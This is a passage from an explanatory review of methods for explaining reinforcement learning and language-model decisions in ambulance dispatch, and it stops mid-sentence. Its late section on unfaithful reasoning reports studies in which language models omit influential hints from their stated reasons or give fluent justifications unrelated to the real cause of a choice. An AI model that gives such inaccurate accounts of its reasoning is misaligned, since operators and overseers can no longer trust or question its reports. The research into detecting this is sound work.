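Albert's priority lists performed almost as well as the best unrestricted policy. In Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's simulations of San Francisco with 50 ambulances, a linear model did worse than both nearest-unit benchmarks, by 8 and 4 per cent. These results do not necessarily conflict, because they compare different kinds of policy with different benchmarks.

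Albert had the software find the best possible lists, so any loss comes from the restriction to lists. The San Francisco model learned by imitation from a limited number of situations, so its poor result may come from the training rather than the linear form.

The San Francisco model also had a harder task, because it chose where ambulances wait as well as which one to send, whereas Albert's ambulances always return to the same station. Albert tested the lists in the same model used to compute them, with call rates known exactly, while Rautenstrauß and Schiffer used real calls from days outside the training data. Lists based on last year's call rates would probably also perform somewhat worse in a real city.

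In Albert's cases, even the nearest-unit rule was typically within 2.5 per cent of the optimum, so a gap of 0.12 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. A more informative measure is how much of the possible improvement over the nearest-unit rule the lists achieved. Averaged over all 125 cases, the nearest-unit rule fell about 1.6 per cent short of the optimum and the lists about 0.04 per cent. The lists therefore achieved roughly 97 per cent of the possible improvement, which is still a strong result for a policy that fits on a card.

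The lists often recommended different ambulances from the unrestricted policy but earned nearly the same total reward. Very different policies can therefore perform almost equally well, and when they do, a service loses little by choosing one that people can read. Whether this holds for 50 ambulances is unknown. To find out, researchers would have to compare the best readable policy they can find with the best neural network on the same calls. MacLachlan and colleagues compared their evolved rules only with hand-made ones. Hu and colleagues report that their programs outperformed neural networks on public test problems. This suggests that simple policies sometimes perform no worse, but the evidence covers only factory scheduling.

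A readable policy can also depend on a forecast that readers can't see in it. The list "B, then A" is right for the low-priority caller only while the service expects more than about 0.11 life-threatening calls in the town centre. If a neural network forecasts the calls and the service recomputes its lists every hour, the order might switch at 11 pm without explanation. The service could print the assumption beside the list, for example "B, then A, while we expect more than one life-threatening call in the centre per nine such absences". Dispatchers could then question the assumption, but they still couldn't see how the network produced its forecast.

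## Computing explanations for policies that people cannot read

A service may choose a neural network because it performs better, or use readable lists that depend on a network's forecast. In both cases, explaining why the network returned a particular answer requires a further calculation. The main methods split the expected cost into parts, search for a change that would have reversed the choice, or measure how much each input contributed.

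### Splitting the expected cost by kind of harm

An ordinary value network returns one number for each action, here 44 for A and 13 for B, which mixes the present caller's delay with everyone else's. Reward decomposition keeps them apart. Developers list the kinds of harm that count, and the network learns a separate estimate for each:

C(s, a) = Σ C_k(s, a)

Here C(s, a) is the total expected cost of action a in state s, and C_k is the part that comes from harm of kind k. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) traces this design to van Seijen and colleagues, who introduced it in 2017 to speed up learning. In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues suggested using the separate estimates to explain individual decisions. To compare two actions, a program subtracts them term by term:

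| Kind of harm | Send A | Send B | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for this caller | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Delay for later callers | 40 | 4 | +36 |
| Total | 44 | 13 | +31 |

The last column shows why the policy sends B instead of A. Sending B makes this caller wait 5 minutes longer but saves later callers 36 weighted minutes, a net gain of 31. A program can put such figures into a prepared sentence, as *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) does for a robot arm that grasps objects and a flying robot that lands. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) describes a different display, a heat map of the estimates for each subtask.

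The table still doesn't show how the minutes are weighted. The 36 weighted minutes are 3.6 expected minutes of delay for life-threatening calls, multiplied by ten. A display that did would read "5 minutes more for this caller, 3.6 minutes fewer on average for life-threatening callers, with each of those minutes counted ten times".

A table that covers many kinds of harm is too long to read during a call. Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed showing only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For the two ambulances, that is the single entry of 36. In the variant where A's departure adds 2 weighted minutes in each of 20 districts, B's disadvantages come to 9 (5 for the caller and 4 in B's own area), so any five districts, which total 10, are enough. The shorter list is accurate, but the choice of five is arbitrary, and a dispatcher could easily conclude that the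 other fifteen don't matter.

Developers also have to train the separate estimates consistently. After each simulated step, the program corrects the estimate for harm of kind k:

C_k(s, a) ← C_k(s, a) + α [c_k + γ C_k(s′, a\*) − C_k(s, a)]

The harm just suffered is c_k, and a\* is the action with the lowest total harm in the next state s′. All the estimates must use the same a\*. Suppose instead that each used the action with the lowest harm of its own kind, and the next decision was the one between A and B. The estimate for the present caller would use A, at 4, and the estimate for later callers would use B, also at 4. The two would add up to 8, although no available action has a total harm below 13.

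Once the network is trained, computing an explanation takes only a subtraction, so the dispatcher doesn't have to wait for it. The separate estimates can share most of the network's layers, and *Integrating Policy Summaries* reports that separating them did not noticeably harm learning in a simulated highway-driving task. But developers have to plan for separate estimates before training. For a finished network, they could run the policy in a simulator, record each kind of harm and train a second model on the results. The second model's estimates might then differ from those of the network that makes the decisions.

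A term-by-term table can look convincing even when its estimates are wrong. If the network has badly overestimated calls in the town centre, the figure of 40 still correctly explains why it chose B, but the statement about later callers is false. To the extent that the simulator is accurate, developers can test for this by starting it from the same situation, sending A, letting the policy continue and adding up each kind of harm. They need many runs, because most contain no life-threatening call in the centre and each one that occurs adds 80 weighted minutes. If calls come in independently, the average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 6 weighted minutes, and 1,000 runs reduce it to about 2.

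### Finding what would have changed the choice

For the two ambulances, the threshold of about 0.11 life-threatening calls in the centre is the point at which sending either one carries the same penalty. If λ is the number of such calls expected there, the penalty is 4 + 80λ for sending A and 13 for sending B. Grading the present call as life-threatening would also reverse the choice (80 against 94).

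Without an equation to solve, an analyst can still find where a neural network's choice changes by querying it repeatedly, varying one input and keeping the rest fixed. Suppose the network returns A for 0 expected calls and B for 0.5. The analyst tries the midpoint, 0.25, and gets B, so the threshold must be lower. The next midpoints are 0.125 (B), 0.063 (A), 0.094 (A), 0.109 (A) and 0.117 (B). After eight queries, the analyst knows the choice changes between 0.109 and 0.117.

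The time required depends on how fast the policy answers. The trained placement policy in Nashville takes 0.22 seconds per decision, so eight queries take less than two seconds. The tree search it was compared with takes about three minutes per decision, so eight queries take about 24 minutes, which is acceptable for an investigator but too slow for a dispatcher. The halving method assumes that the choice changes only once. A network might send A at 0.05, B at 0.2 and A again at 0.3, so a careful analyst would check values across the whole range.

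When several inputs may change together, the program looks for the closest situation s′ in which the policy would have chosen differently:

minimise d(s, s′) subject to π(s′) = "send A"

The function d measures how far s′ is from the real situation s. Someone has to decide whether adding one free ambulance is a larger or smaller change than halving the number of expected calls, and that choice can determine which explanation appears on the screen. The search also grows quickly. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are 4,525 ways to change up to three of them, and trying them one after another at 0.22 seconds each takes about 17 minutes.

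Some recommendations don't need an explanation. *Personalized Decision Supports based on Theory of Mind Modeling and Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a system that predicts what a person is about to do and intervenes only when that differs from its own recommendation. It then gives a counterfactual explanation that takes into account what the person seems to believe. For a dispatcher who usually sends the nearest unit, such a system would show nothing when it also recommended A and would give an explanation when it recommended B.

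Counterfactuals have also helped people supervise drones. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) describes COGLE, a system that explains how a learned policy flies supplies to field units in mountains. COGLE answers "why?" questions using counterfactuals, next to a map that highlights the risks. Hickling and colleagues considered it especially useful that the operator got the explanation before the drone acted, while the operator could still change the plan.

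### Counterfactuals that could not have happened

A search that changes one input at a time can produce a situation that never occurs. Suppose the analyst lowers the expected calls in the centre to 0.1 but leaves the inputs "Saturday, 11 pm" and "six calls in the last hour" unchanged. This combination never appeared in training, and the network's answer to it may have little to do with how it behaves on real evenings. It is true that the network would return A for those inputs, but a dispatcher would be wrong to take this as a guide to quieter nights.

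The program can avoid unrealistic cases by searching only recorded or simulated situations. It might find that on Tuesday at 3 am, with the same two ambulances free, the policy sent A to a similar call. But that case differs from Saturday night in several ways at once, so the dispatcher has to guess which difference mattered.

Developers can test a counterfactual by running the policy on it to confirm that the choice changes. They can then measure how far the counterfactual is from the nearest recorded situation, and make the change slightly larger to see whether the new choice holds. If the network switches away from B at 0.11 expected calls but returns to B at 0.09, the switch at 0.11 was a quirk of the network, and 0.11 is a poor threshold to give an operator.

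These tests can show that the policy would have sent A if the call had been graded life-threatening, but they do not show what would have happened to the patient. A coroner who asks whether the patient would have survived if A had gone needs medical evidence about those five minutes.

Researchers have studied this kind of explanation less than its usefulness to operators might suggest. Saulières notes that counterfactual methods are under-represented in research on explaining reinforcement learning, citing a review by Jasmina Gajcin and Ivana Dusparic. In *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, Butt and Schäfer (2024) aim to rank a policy's inputs first and later explain why it took one action and not another.

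### Measuring the contribution of each input

Feature attribution divides the credit for an output among the inputs. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which come from 1950s game theory, where they share out a payoff among players who cooperate. Here the players are inputs, and the value for input i is:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs. The term v(S) is the network's output when the inputs in S have their present values and all others have baseline values, such as those of a typical evening. The factor in front is the probability that exactly the inputs in S change before i when all n inputs change from baseline to present values one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of input i is therefore the average change in the output when i changes, taken over all possible orders.

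Suppose that on a typical evening ambulance C is free in the town centre and can cover it alone, and the service expects 0.1 life-threatening calls there while A is away. Tonight C is busy and the service expects 0.5. Comparing only A and B, the totals are:

| What differs from a typical evening | Total for A | Total for B | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 13 | −9 |
| More calls expected | 4 | 13 | −9 |
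| C busy | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Both | 44 | 13 | +31 |

If C's status changes first, it raises B's advantage by 8. If it changes second, it raises the advantage by 40, so its average value is 24. The expected calls add 0 if they change first and 32 if they change second, so their average value is 16. The two values add up to 40, the difference in B's advantage between a typical evening and tonight.

The attribution "C busy: 24, expected calls: 16" is correct, but it doesn't answer the dispatcher's question, "why not the nearest unit?" The dispatcher is objecting to the five extra minutes, which get a value of zero because they are the same tonight as on a typical evening. The values also don't show that both changes were needed to lead to B, or how much quieter the centre would have to be before A was the better choice.

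The result is worse if developers explain only the score of the recommended action. B's total is 13 in all four rows, so both inputs have a Shapley value of zero. The policy sends B because A has a worse score, which an attribution for B's score cannot show. Developers would have to explain the difference between the two scores, so the program would first need a way to identify which alternative the dispatcher had in mind.

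A ranking of inputs can also be accurate without giving the operator any new information. Hickling and colleagues describe a study by Liessner and colleagues of a policy that controls a car's speed. As expected, the current speed limit and the car's own speed ranked as the most important inputs. A dispatcher is similarly unlikely to learn much from a screen that ranks "distance" and "number of free ambulances" first.

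### Computing cost and errors of attribution

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the network for every combination of inputs. That takes about a million runs for 20 inputs, and each additional input doubles the number. Programs therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations or use the network's structure to speed up the calculation. SHAP is the most widely used software for this. Research continues on the theory, for example in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), and on estimates that need less computation, for example in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

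LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the present situation, runs the policy on each and fits a simple model to the results, prioritising the copies closest to the original. The simple model's weights are the explanation. LIME is usually faster than SHAP, but its simple model may fit the policy poorly. If LIME tries values between 0.4 and 0.6 for the expected calls in the centre, the policy returns B every time, so the simple model gives expected calls no weight, even though the choice depends heavily on them near 0.11 and only there.

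Shapley values have a similar weakness. To calculate v(S), the program combines some of tonight's values with some typical ones, so it may give the network an evening on which C is both busy with a patient and parked at its station. Hickling and colleagues describe a related problem in work by Heuillet and colleagues, who used Shapley values to measure how much each member of a team of up to six software agents contributed to a joint reward. They had to choose a substitute for any agent they left out. An agent that did nothing was the most neutral choice, because random actions could do serious damage and distort the result. An analyst measuring each ambulance's contribution to a placement plan would face the same decision.

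Inputs that rise and fall together also make explanation difficult. If the network receives both the hour and the number of recent calls, the credit for its decision on a busy Saturday night may go to either input or be split between them, and the ranking of inputs may change with the baseline.

A deletion test can show whether an attribution is faithful. Developers set the highest-ranked input to its baseline value and check whether the output changes more than when they do the same to a randomly chosen input. Because this test also alters inputs, it can produce the same impossible combinations of inputs as the attribution method it is checking. Another test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't have depended on what the network had learned.

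### A controller for power-system emergencies

In *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied feature attribution to a learned controller for grid emergencies. A 2020 conference paper had used SHAP for the same purpose. Such a controller might disconnect some customers when the voltage falls, to stop the failure from spreading. According to Butt and Schäfer, the 2022 study used a "deep explainer" to obtain initial interpretations of a model that had been a black box. A deep explainer approximates Shapley values by passing the difference between the present inputs and a baseline back through the network's layers, which avoids running the network for every combination of inputs.

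A ranking of measurements helps an engineer check the controller before use. If the voltage near the fault ranks first, the controller is responding to a sensible signal, but if the time of day ranks first, something may have gone wrong in training. An operator would want to know why the controller cut off this town and not the next one, and whether a smaller cut would have been enough. A comparison of expected costs or a counterfactual could answer those questions, though often only after the event.

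Butt and Schäfer similarly distinguish between interpretations, which measure the importance of inputs, and full explanations. They report that current work on energy systems mostly provides interpretations. Yet they want explanations for practical reasons. Operators have to be convinced of an action to stabilise the grid, and investigators must be able to examine any damage afterwards.

### Explaining a forecast and a policy together

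A dispatch system may contain two networks, one that forecasts calls and one that uses the forecast to choose an action. An explanation of only the second network could include "0.5 life-threatening calls expected in the centre" but would not show where that number came from. *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for explaining advisory systems with this structure. The researchers tested it in simulation on a drone that fights forest fires and a taxi that looks for passengers.

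The simulated taxi moves around a grid of 20 by 20 squares in ten-minute steps. One network predicts how many people will want a taxi in each square, from inputs such as recent requests, the hour and the weather. Schleibaum and colleagues trained and validated it on 186 million trips in New York. A second network advises the driver where to go next, based on the predictions and the number of available taxis. The ADESSE display explains the advice in three parts:

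- a short list of the inputs that contributed most to the forecast for a location the driver selects
- a heat map that summarises demand and supply in every square
- an arrow in every square, showing what the policy would advise if the taxi were there

SHAP produces the list. It took more than two minutes for most models when applied to the whole adviser, but it is fast enough for a few individual forecasts. In an ambulance version, the list might show "street festival" as a main reason for the forecast of 0.5 calls in the centre. A dispatcher who knew the festival had ended could then discount the forecast.

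The heat map uses a formula that the researchers wrote themselves. For each square with at least one available taxi, the index is:

0.75 × (predicted requests ÷ available taxis) + 0.25 × (predicted requests ÷ average requests per square)

If no taxi is available in a square, the index is zero, however many people are waiting. The same formula applied to ambulances would give a district with no available ambulance the same colour as one where nobody needs help. Designers could easily correct this, but the policy doesn't use the index, so the map would still show what the designers considered important, which may not be what determined the advice.

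The program computes the arrows directly from the policy by moving the taxi to each square in turn, leaving everything else unchanged and recording the policy's advice. It makes an arrow darker where the choice of action matters more, measured as the difference between the highest and lowest expected returns among the possible actions. For the two ambulances, this difference is 31. But the measure can mislead when one option is very bad. If the expected returns are −11 for sending A, −10 for B and −60 for a distant ambulance D, the difference is 50, and the display would mark the decision as important although it hardly matters whether A or B goes. For dispatch, the difference between the two best actions would be more useful.

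Schleibaum and colleagues measured how long ADESSE took to produce an explanation on a laptop and compared it with LIME applied to the whole adviser. On the 20-by-20 taxi grid, ADESSE took 1.3 seconds and LIME took 10.0. On the largest taxi grid, 80 by 80, ADESSE took 25.5 seconds and LIME took 41.2, although they state that ADESSE needs only a few seconds for every model. They also compared the size of the explanations, but did not test whether either method's explanations were faithful to the adviser.

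### The ADESSE user study

Schleibaum and colleagues then asked 28 people to play a game as the taxi driver. Each played one round of twelve steps with ADESSE explanations and another with LIME explanations, which consisted of five separate maps. Half the participants, chosen at random, started with LIME. After each round, they rated seven statements, such as whether the explanations were complete and helped them decide.

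| Measure | ADESSE | LIME | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to choose an action | 38.8 | 52.8 | 0.007 |
| Average total reward | 98.2 | 90.2 | 0.080 |

Participants rated ADESSE significantly higher on all seven statements. They also took 27 per cent less time to choose, probably because they had less to read. The reward was about 9 per cent higher. The abstract presents this as a finding, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level the researchers had set. Schleibaum and colleagues recorded how often participants followed the advice but do not report the result.

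The study had no round with advice alone, so it can't show whether either explanation was better than none. LIME may also have been a weak baseline, since its five maps treat the forecast and the policy as a single unit. The participants were not professional drivers playing under pressure, and half had a master's degree or doctorate. The times appear to be in seconds, so even the faster average is about four times as long as a dispatcher typically needs to send a unit.

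*A systematic review of human-centered explainability in reinforcement learning* (Moll and Dorsch, 2025) distinguishes explanations that state the reason from displays that leave users to infer it. The heat map and arrows are displays of this kind. A driver with ten minutes until the next move can study a map, but one sentence about the centre would probably help a dispatcher more.

### Testing explanations on departures from the rule

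A distilled copy can also serve as an explanation of the network it imitates. Saulières lists 34 studies that train such copies, half of them using decision trees. *Enhanced Oblique Decision Tree Enabled Policy Extraction for Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to a controller for grid emergencies. In an oblique tree, each branch can test a weighted sum of several measurements instead of one, so the tree can be smaller but each branch is harder to read. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) addresses a different grid task, relieving overloaded lines by changing how they connect at substations. It argues that operators must be able to audit the recommendations, even when performance on test problems is good.

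The usual test of a readable copy of a policy is how often it agrees with the original, but this can be very misleading for dispatch. If a network sends the nearest unit in 95 of 100 cases, the rule "always send the nearest unit" agrees with it 95 per cent of the time but explains none of the other five decisions, which are the ones an operator would question. Developers should therefore report agreement separately for the cases where the network departs from the rule.

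Developers could test every method in this section more strictly by building a simulator where they know the right answer. For example, they could make cover for the town centre the only possible reason to pass over the nearest ambulance, train a network there and confirm that it has learned to do so. A method would fail the test if it then gave traffic as the reason. Passing would not prove that the method works for a real city, where several reasons may combine, but failing would be a good reason not to show its output to dispatchers.

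Even a faithful explanation may not lead to better decisions, and few studies test whether it does. *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning* (Wells and Bednarz, 2021) reviewed 25 papers and, according to Hickling and colleagues, found little testing, mostly simple demonstrations, and explanations that contained too much information. Moll and Dorsch examined research published between 2017 and 2025 and found that studies still rarely measure whether decisions improve. Satisfaction ratings can't replace that measurement, because a dispatcher could easily rate the false remark about traffic on A's route as perfectly clear.

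## Written rationales from language models

The table of weighted minutes for A and B contains the reason for sending B, but doesn't put it into words. A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate more text, can write such an explanation for almost any decision. How far an operator can rely on the explanation depends on the model's role in the decision. The model may describe a choice that a separate planner has already made, or it may receive a written rule and then act on it. It may also choose the ambulance and give the reason in a single answer, in which case nothing outside that answer shows how it made the choice.

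### Describing a tree search afterwards

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, built a system that answers questions about the possible futures an online planner has simulated. Earlier systems, such as LogiEx, also used a language model to write the answer, but experts first had to define logical templates for the questions and redesign them when the planning problem changed. Lu and colleagues replaced the templates with a detailed prompt and the records of the search.

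The planner saves its whole tree. For each situation it reached, the tree holds the number of visits, the estimated value, the available actions and what followed from them. When a user asks a question, the system works in four steps:

- Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, identifies the type of question and the situation, action or sequence of actions that the user means.
- A set of hand-written rules checks whether the search explored that part of the tree enough to support an answer.
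- If it did not, the planner runs more simulations from that point, without starting the search again.
- The language model writes an explanation from the visit counts, values and risks.

The extra simulations would matter in dispatch because tree search runs few simulations of options that look poor, and sending the nearest ambulance may be one of them. If the search simulated sending A only 25 times, its estimate of 44 weighted minutes would have a standard error of about 11. If the dispatcher asked "why not A?", another 375 simulations would reduce the error to about 3, but the dispatcher would have to wait for them.

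Lu and colleagues tested the system on FrozenLake, a small game in which a character crosses slippery ice and does not always move in the intended direction. They wrote 21 questions and paired each with a saved tree. The check for sufficient evidence was right every time. The language model identified the situation correctly in 20 cases but the action in only 15. In a control room, misidentifying the action could produce an explanation about the wrong ambulance, so the screen should show the question as the system understood it.

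The researchers then checked whether each explanation mentioned the planner's choice, the action the user had asked about and the risks. Fifteen of the 21 explanations passed all the checks, and most of the others left out the planner's choice. An explanation with incorrect figures can still pass, because the researchers checked only whether each item was mentioned.

The published sample explanation gives two different figures for the same risk. It justifies a move to the left partly by the high risk of moving down, which it puts at 34.1 per cent. A few lines later it puts the risk of moving down at 78.4 per cent and the risk of moving left at 58.4 per cent. If the first figure were right, moving down would have been safer than moving left. Lu and colleagues note that the sample is long and omits some of the available moves. They call their results preliminary and have not yet tested the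 explanations on users.

### Choosing a rule before the action

In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the system chooses a written rule before it acts. Two of the three test settings simulate a maternity unit with five devices for monitoring vital signs. A new mother arrives at each step and must receive a device. Once all five are in use, the system has to take one from another patient, who can't get it back.

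For each decision, a program describes the situation in words, and the language model GPT-4o mini writes a short paragraph about the consequences of each action. The model then proposes five rules, each with some background and a statement of why it applies now. One rule was to take devices from patients whose vital signs vary little, because they are less likely to change suddenly. A small neural network selects one of the five rules. The language model receives this rule, the description and its earlier paragraph, outputs an action, and then explains the action in one to three sentences.

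To compare the rules, the system converts the text of each into a list of 768 numbers. The selecting network combines these lists with the patients' measurements and gives each rule i a score α_i. The probability of selecting that rule is:

p_i = exp(α_i) / Σ exp(α_j)

The sum runs over all five rules. If one rule scores 2, another scores 1 and the rest score far lower, the system picks the first about 73 per cent of the time and the second about 27 per cent. This variation helps the network try different rules during training. In live use, though, the system could pick different rules in two identical situations and perhaps take different actions, which would be hard to justify to an investigator. An ambulance service would probably want the highest-scoring rule every time.

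Training changes only the selecting network, not the language model. After each action, the network receives this reward:

r = r_env + (q₁ + q₂ + q₃) / 3

Here r_env measures the outcome, such as how far the mothers' vital signs are from normal. The other terms come from asking the language model whether the rule alone is enough to infer the best action, whether it contains enough detail about the present situation, and whether it fits the action taken. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0. Tec and colleagues train the network with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards varied choices so that the network doesn't settle on one rule too early.

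For the two ambulances, the candidate rules might include "send the nearest unit" and "for a low-priority call, keep the last free ambulance in the centre". After enough simulated shifts, the network could learn to prefer the second rule on busy evenings. But it can only select from the five rules the language model proposes, so if none of them is about cover, the network can't learn to keep ambulance A back.

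### Results in the maternity units and for heat alerts

The two maternity units use patient data from Mbarara in Uganda and from a hospital in Boston. In the third setting, the system decides whether to issue a public heat alert. It has a limited number of alerts for the season, and alerts lose some of their effect when issued close together.

Tec and colleagues compared the system with the same language model reasoning step by step but without a trained selector. They also compared it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which worked directly on the measurements and produced no written rationales. Every method trained for 2,000 steps, and PPO also had a longer run of 100,000 steps.

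| Setting | Against step-by-step reasoning | Against PPO, equal training | Against PPO, 50 times the training | Readers' preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | Better | Better | Worse | Clearly for the rule-based explanations |
| Boston | Better | Better | Worse | Not surveyed |
| Heat alerts | Better | Better | Better | For the rule-based explanations |

The longer PPO run is the fairer comparison for a service that can simulate any number of shifts. The system with written rules performed somewhat worse than that run in both maternity units, though each comparison averages only three training runs. Further tests suggest that the rules and the training both contributed to performance, since the system did worse when it used rules without a trained selector or trained the selector on free-form paragraphs instead of rules.

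In the survey of explanations, about 40 people read a description of the task and the situation, then chose between an explanation from the rule-based system and one from step-by-step reasoning. They also judged whether the explanations contained hallucinations, meaning false or invented statements. In the Ugandan cases, participants identified hallucinations in the step-by-step explanations in 42.4 per cent of responses, and far less often in the rule-based ones. Readers can notice a statement that contradicts the description, but they can't tell whether the rule led to the action.

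In another test, Tec and colleagues removed the three questions from the reward for heat alerts. Performance held steady or rose slightly, but the rules became more generic and less useful for predicting the action, at least by the language model's own assessment. Training a network only on outcomes does not favor informative rules, so a developer who wants them has to reward them explicitly.

### Language models that choose and explain

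A language model can also decide by itself which patient goes first. Shekhar, Kimbrell and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Use of a large language model (LLM) for ambulance dispatch and triage*. They gave GPT-4o mini 392 real ambulance requests from a large American city, in groups of four, and asked which patient in each group should have priority. The model had no training for the task. Its choice matched that of a panel of experienced critical care paramedics in 75 of 98 groups (76.5 per cent). Random choice would match in about 25 per cent.

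When the paramedics were unanimous, the model agreed with them in 45 of 48 groups. In the other 50 groups, where the paramedics disagreed, it matched the majority only 30 times. A dispatcher would most want advice in these cases, but the panel's vote is also a poor guide to the right answer in them. Agreement on the choice doesn't show whether a reason the model gave for it would be true.

There is little peer-reviewed evidence beyond this. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published from January 2021 to August 2026. Only two relied mainly on language models, and neither used them on live calls. One was the study by Shekhar and colleagues, which the reviewers rated as high concern for both methods and applicability. In the other, several language models played callers and dispatchers, and physicians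 judged the advice appropriate in 91 per cent of simulated cases. The review excluded preprints and conference papers, where much of the research on language models first appears.

GPT-4o mini is also far behind current models. In *AI4Fire*, Zhao, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the related task of forecasting how many people would be working on a wildfire the next day. They measured each error as a share of the fire's average staffing. Repeating the current day's number gave an average error of 14.6 per cent. All six main models did worse, with errors between 15.7 and 19.3 per cent.

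The researchers then showed the models up to six similar days from earlier fires and what had happened next. This made five of the six models less accurate. Two of them, Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Maverick, applied the median change from those earlier days in 284 and 259 of 300 cases respectively. That rule alone has an error of 24.9 per cent. Choosing the earlier days differently restored most of the lost accuracy for the four proprietary models.

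Zhao and colleagues did not study stated reasons, and they caution that a match with the rule doesn't prove how a model reasoned internally. But comparing a model's forecasts with the rule can expose a doubtful rationale. If the rationale for a forecast cited wind and terrain, but the model's figures nearly always equalled today's staffing multiplied by the median change, a duty officer would have good reason to distrust the rationale.

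A model that makes the choice itself must also weigh different harms against each other. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) argues that a model asked to triage patients without stated priorities still trades off missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. Testing its default choices can't show whether it failed to recognise an emergency or recognised it but gave it too little weight. A language model that sends A might likewise predict few calls in the centre, or it might treat a minute's delay to a life-threatening call as barely worse than a minute's delay to any other. The service should therefore state in the prompt how much weight each harm gets, then test whether the model's choices change when those weights do.

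### Why a fluent reason may be unfaithful

A language model learns to write text that fits what came before. When it explains a choice, a sentence about heavy traffic may fit as well as one about cover, regardless of which factor influenced the choice. Many reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps seem to show more directly how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether they can be trusted.

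Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one version, in which researchers first ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask the question again, adding that a Stanford professor favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably influenced it. Researchers usually count the written reasoning as faithful only if it mentions the hint.

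By this measure, models often leave out what influenced their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 were faithful in as few as 25 per cent of cases for some types of hint. It also reports a keyword analysis in which models acknowledged the hint 87.5 per cent of the time in their intermediate steps but only 28.6 per cent of the time in their final answers. A dispatcher would normally see only the final answer. In a control room, the hint might be a call-taker's remark that A's crew is near the end of its shift. The model could choose B because of that remark and then write only about cover for the centre.

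*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the usual reading of such results. Searching for keywords may mislead in both directions, because written reasoning can leave out the hint and still describe real steps towards the answer, and a model can mention a hint that had no effect on it. The paper's experiments used small models with three to eight billion parameters. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier evidence that reasoning models are considerably more faithful than other language models, though that evidence covers only one type of hint. These objections cast doubt on the exact percentages more than on the basic problem. Omitting an influence from a dispatch rationale is a serious fault even if everything else in it is accurate, because the dispatcher can't question a reason the rationale leaves out.

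Another method is to change the written reasoning and observe the effect on the answer. *Lie to Me* describes experiments that cut the steps short, reworded them or inserted mistakes. If corrupting a step leaves the answer unchanged, that step probably didn't determine it. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes restarting a model many times from different points in its reasoning to find where a hint takes effect. It raises the possibility that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences without appearing in any of them. No single sentence would then be false, so checking each one wouldn't reveal the bias.

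All these experiments use exam-style questions or similar puzzles, so their percentages don't predict how often a dispatch rationale would be unfaithful. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) studies a task closer to allocation and finds a different mismatch. Language models largely share people's view that patients whose behaviour damaged their health bear some moral responsibility, but overwhelmingly don't take this into account when choosing who receives a scarce treatment. The two positions are compatible, and many doctors would defend both. But a service can't infer from a model's stated views how the model will allocate ambulances, so it would have to test the model's choices directly.

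### The gap between rule and action

A language model that explains a choice afterwards can give whichever reason sounds best, even if that reason played no part in the choice. The rule-first design of Tec and colleagues limits this problem more than the others do, because the rule is written before the action and is part of the model's input when it chooses. When the choice comes from a tree search, someone can check the stated reason against the saved simulations, but a model that chooses and explains in one answer leaves no such record.

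The rule still doesn't fully determine the action. For example, "Keep the last free ambulance in the centre" rules out sending A but doesn't specify whether to send B or a more distant unit. The language model also receives the complete description of the situation and its own earlier paragraph, so it may act on something the rule doesn't mention. It writes its explanation after choosing the action, from a prompt that asks why it chose "the optimal action", which encourages it to justify even a poor choice.

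Tec and colleagues asked the language model whether each rule fitted the action taken, and it answered yes at every step. The model may have always followed the rule, or it may approve any plausible pairing. A stricter test would replace the selected rule with one that points to another patient and leave everything else unchanged. If the model still took the device from the same patient, the rule did not determine the choice.

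Developers could close this part of the gap by having ordinary software apply the rule. The scheduling programs of Hu and colleagues work this way. Each if-then line produces the choice directly, with no language model interpreting it. A dispatch system could require every proposed rule in a fixed form, such as "if the call is low-priority and only one free unit covers the centre, exclude that unit and send the nearest of the rest". The screen could then show the rule instead of an explanation written later. Rules could use only terms the software can evaluate, so the language model could no longer propose one based on, say, a caller's tone of voice.

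A neural network would still pick one of the five rules, and the operator would not know why. In the two-ambulance example, "send the nearest unit" is also a sensible rule, and a dispatcher who prefers ambulance A wants to know why the network didn't select that rule. The network's scores don't explain this, so developers would need the methods they use for any other unreadable policy, such as finding how quiet the centre must be before the network selects the nearest-unit rule.

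### Checking a rationale during an incident

Software can test some rationales before an operator sees them. Suppose a language model words the policy's choice like this: "Send B, 9 minutes away. A is the only free unit covering the centre, where we expect 0.5 life-threatening calls before it is back." Three checks apply:

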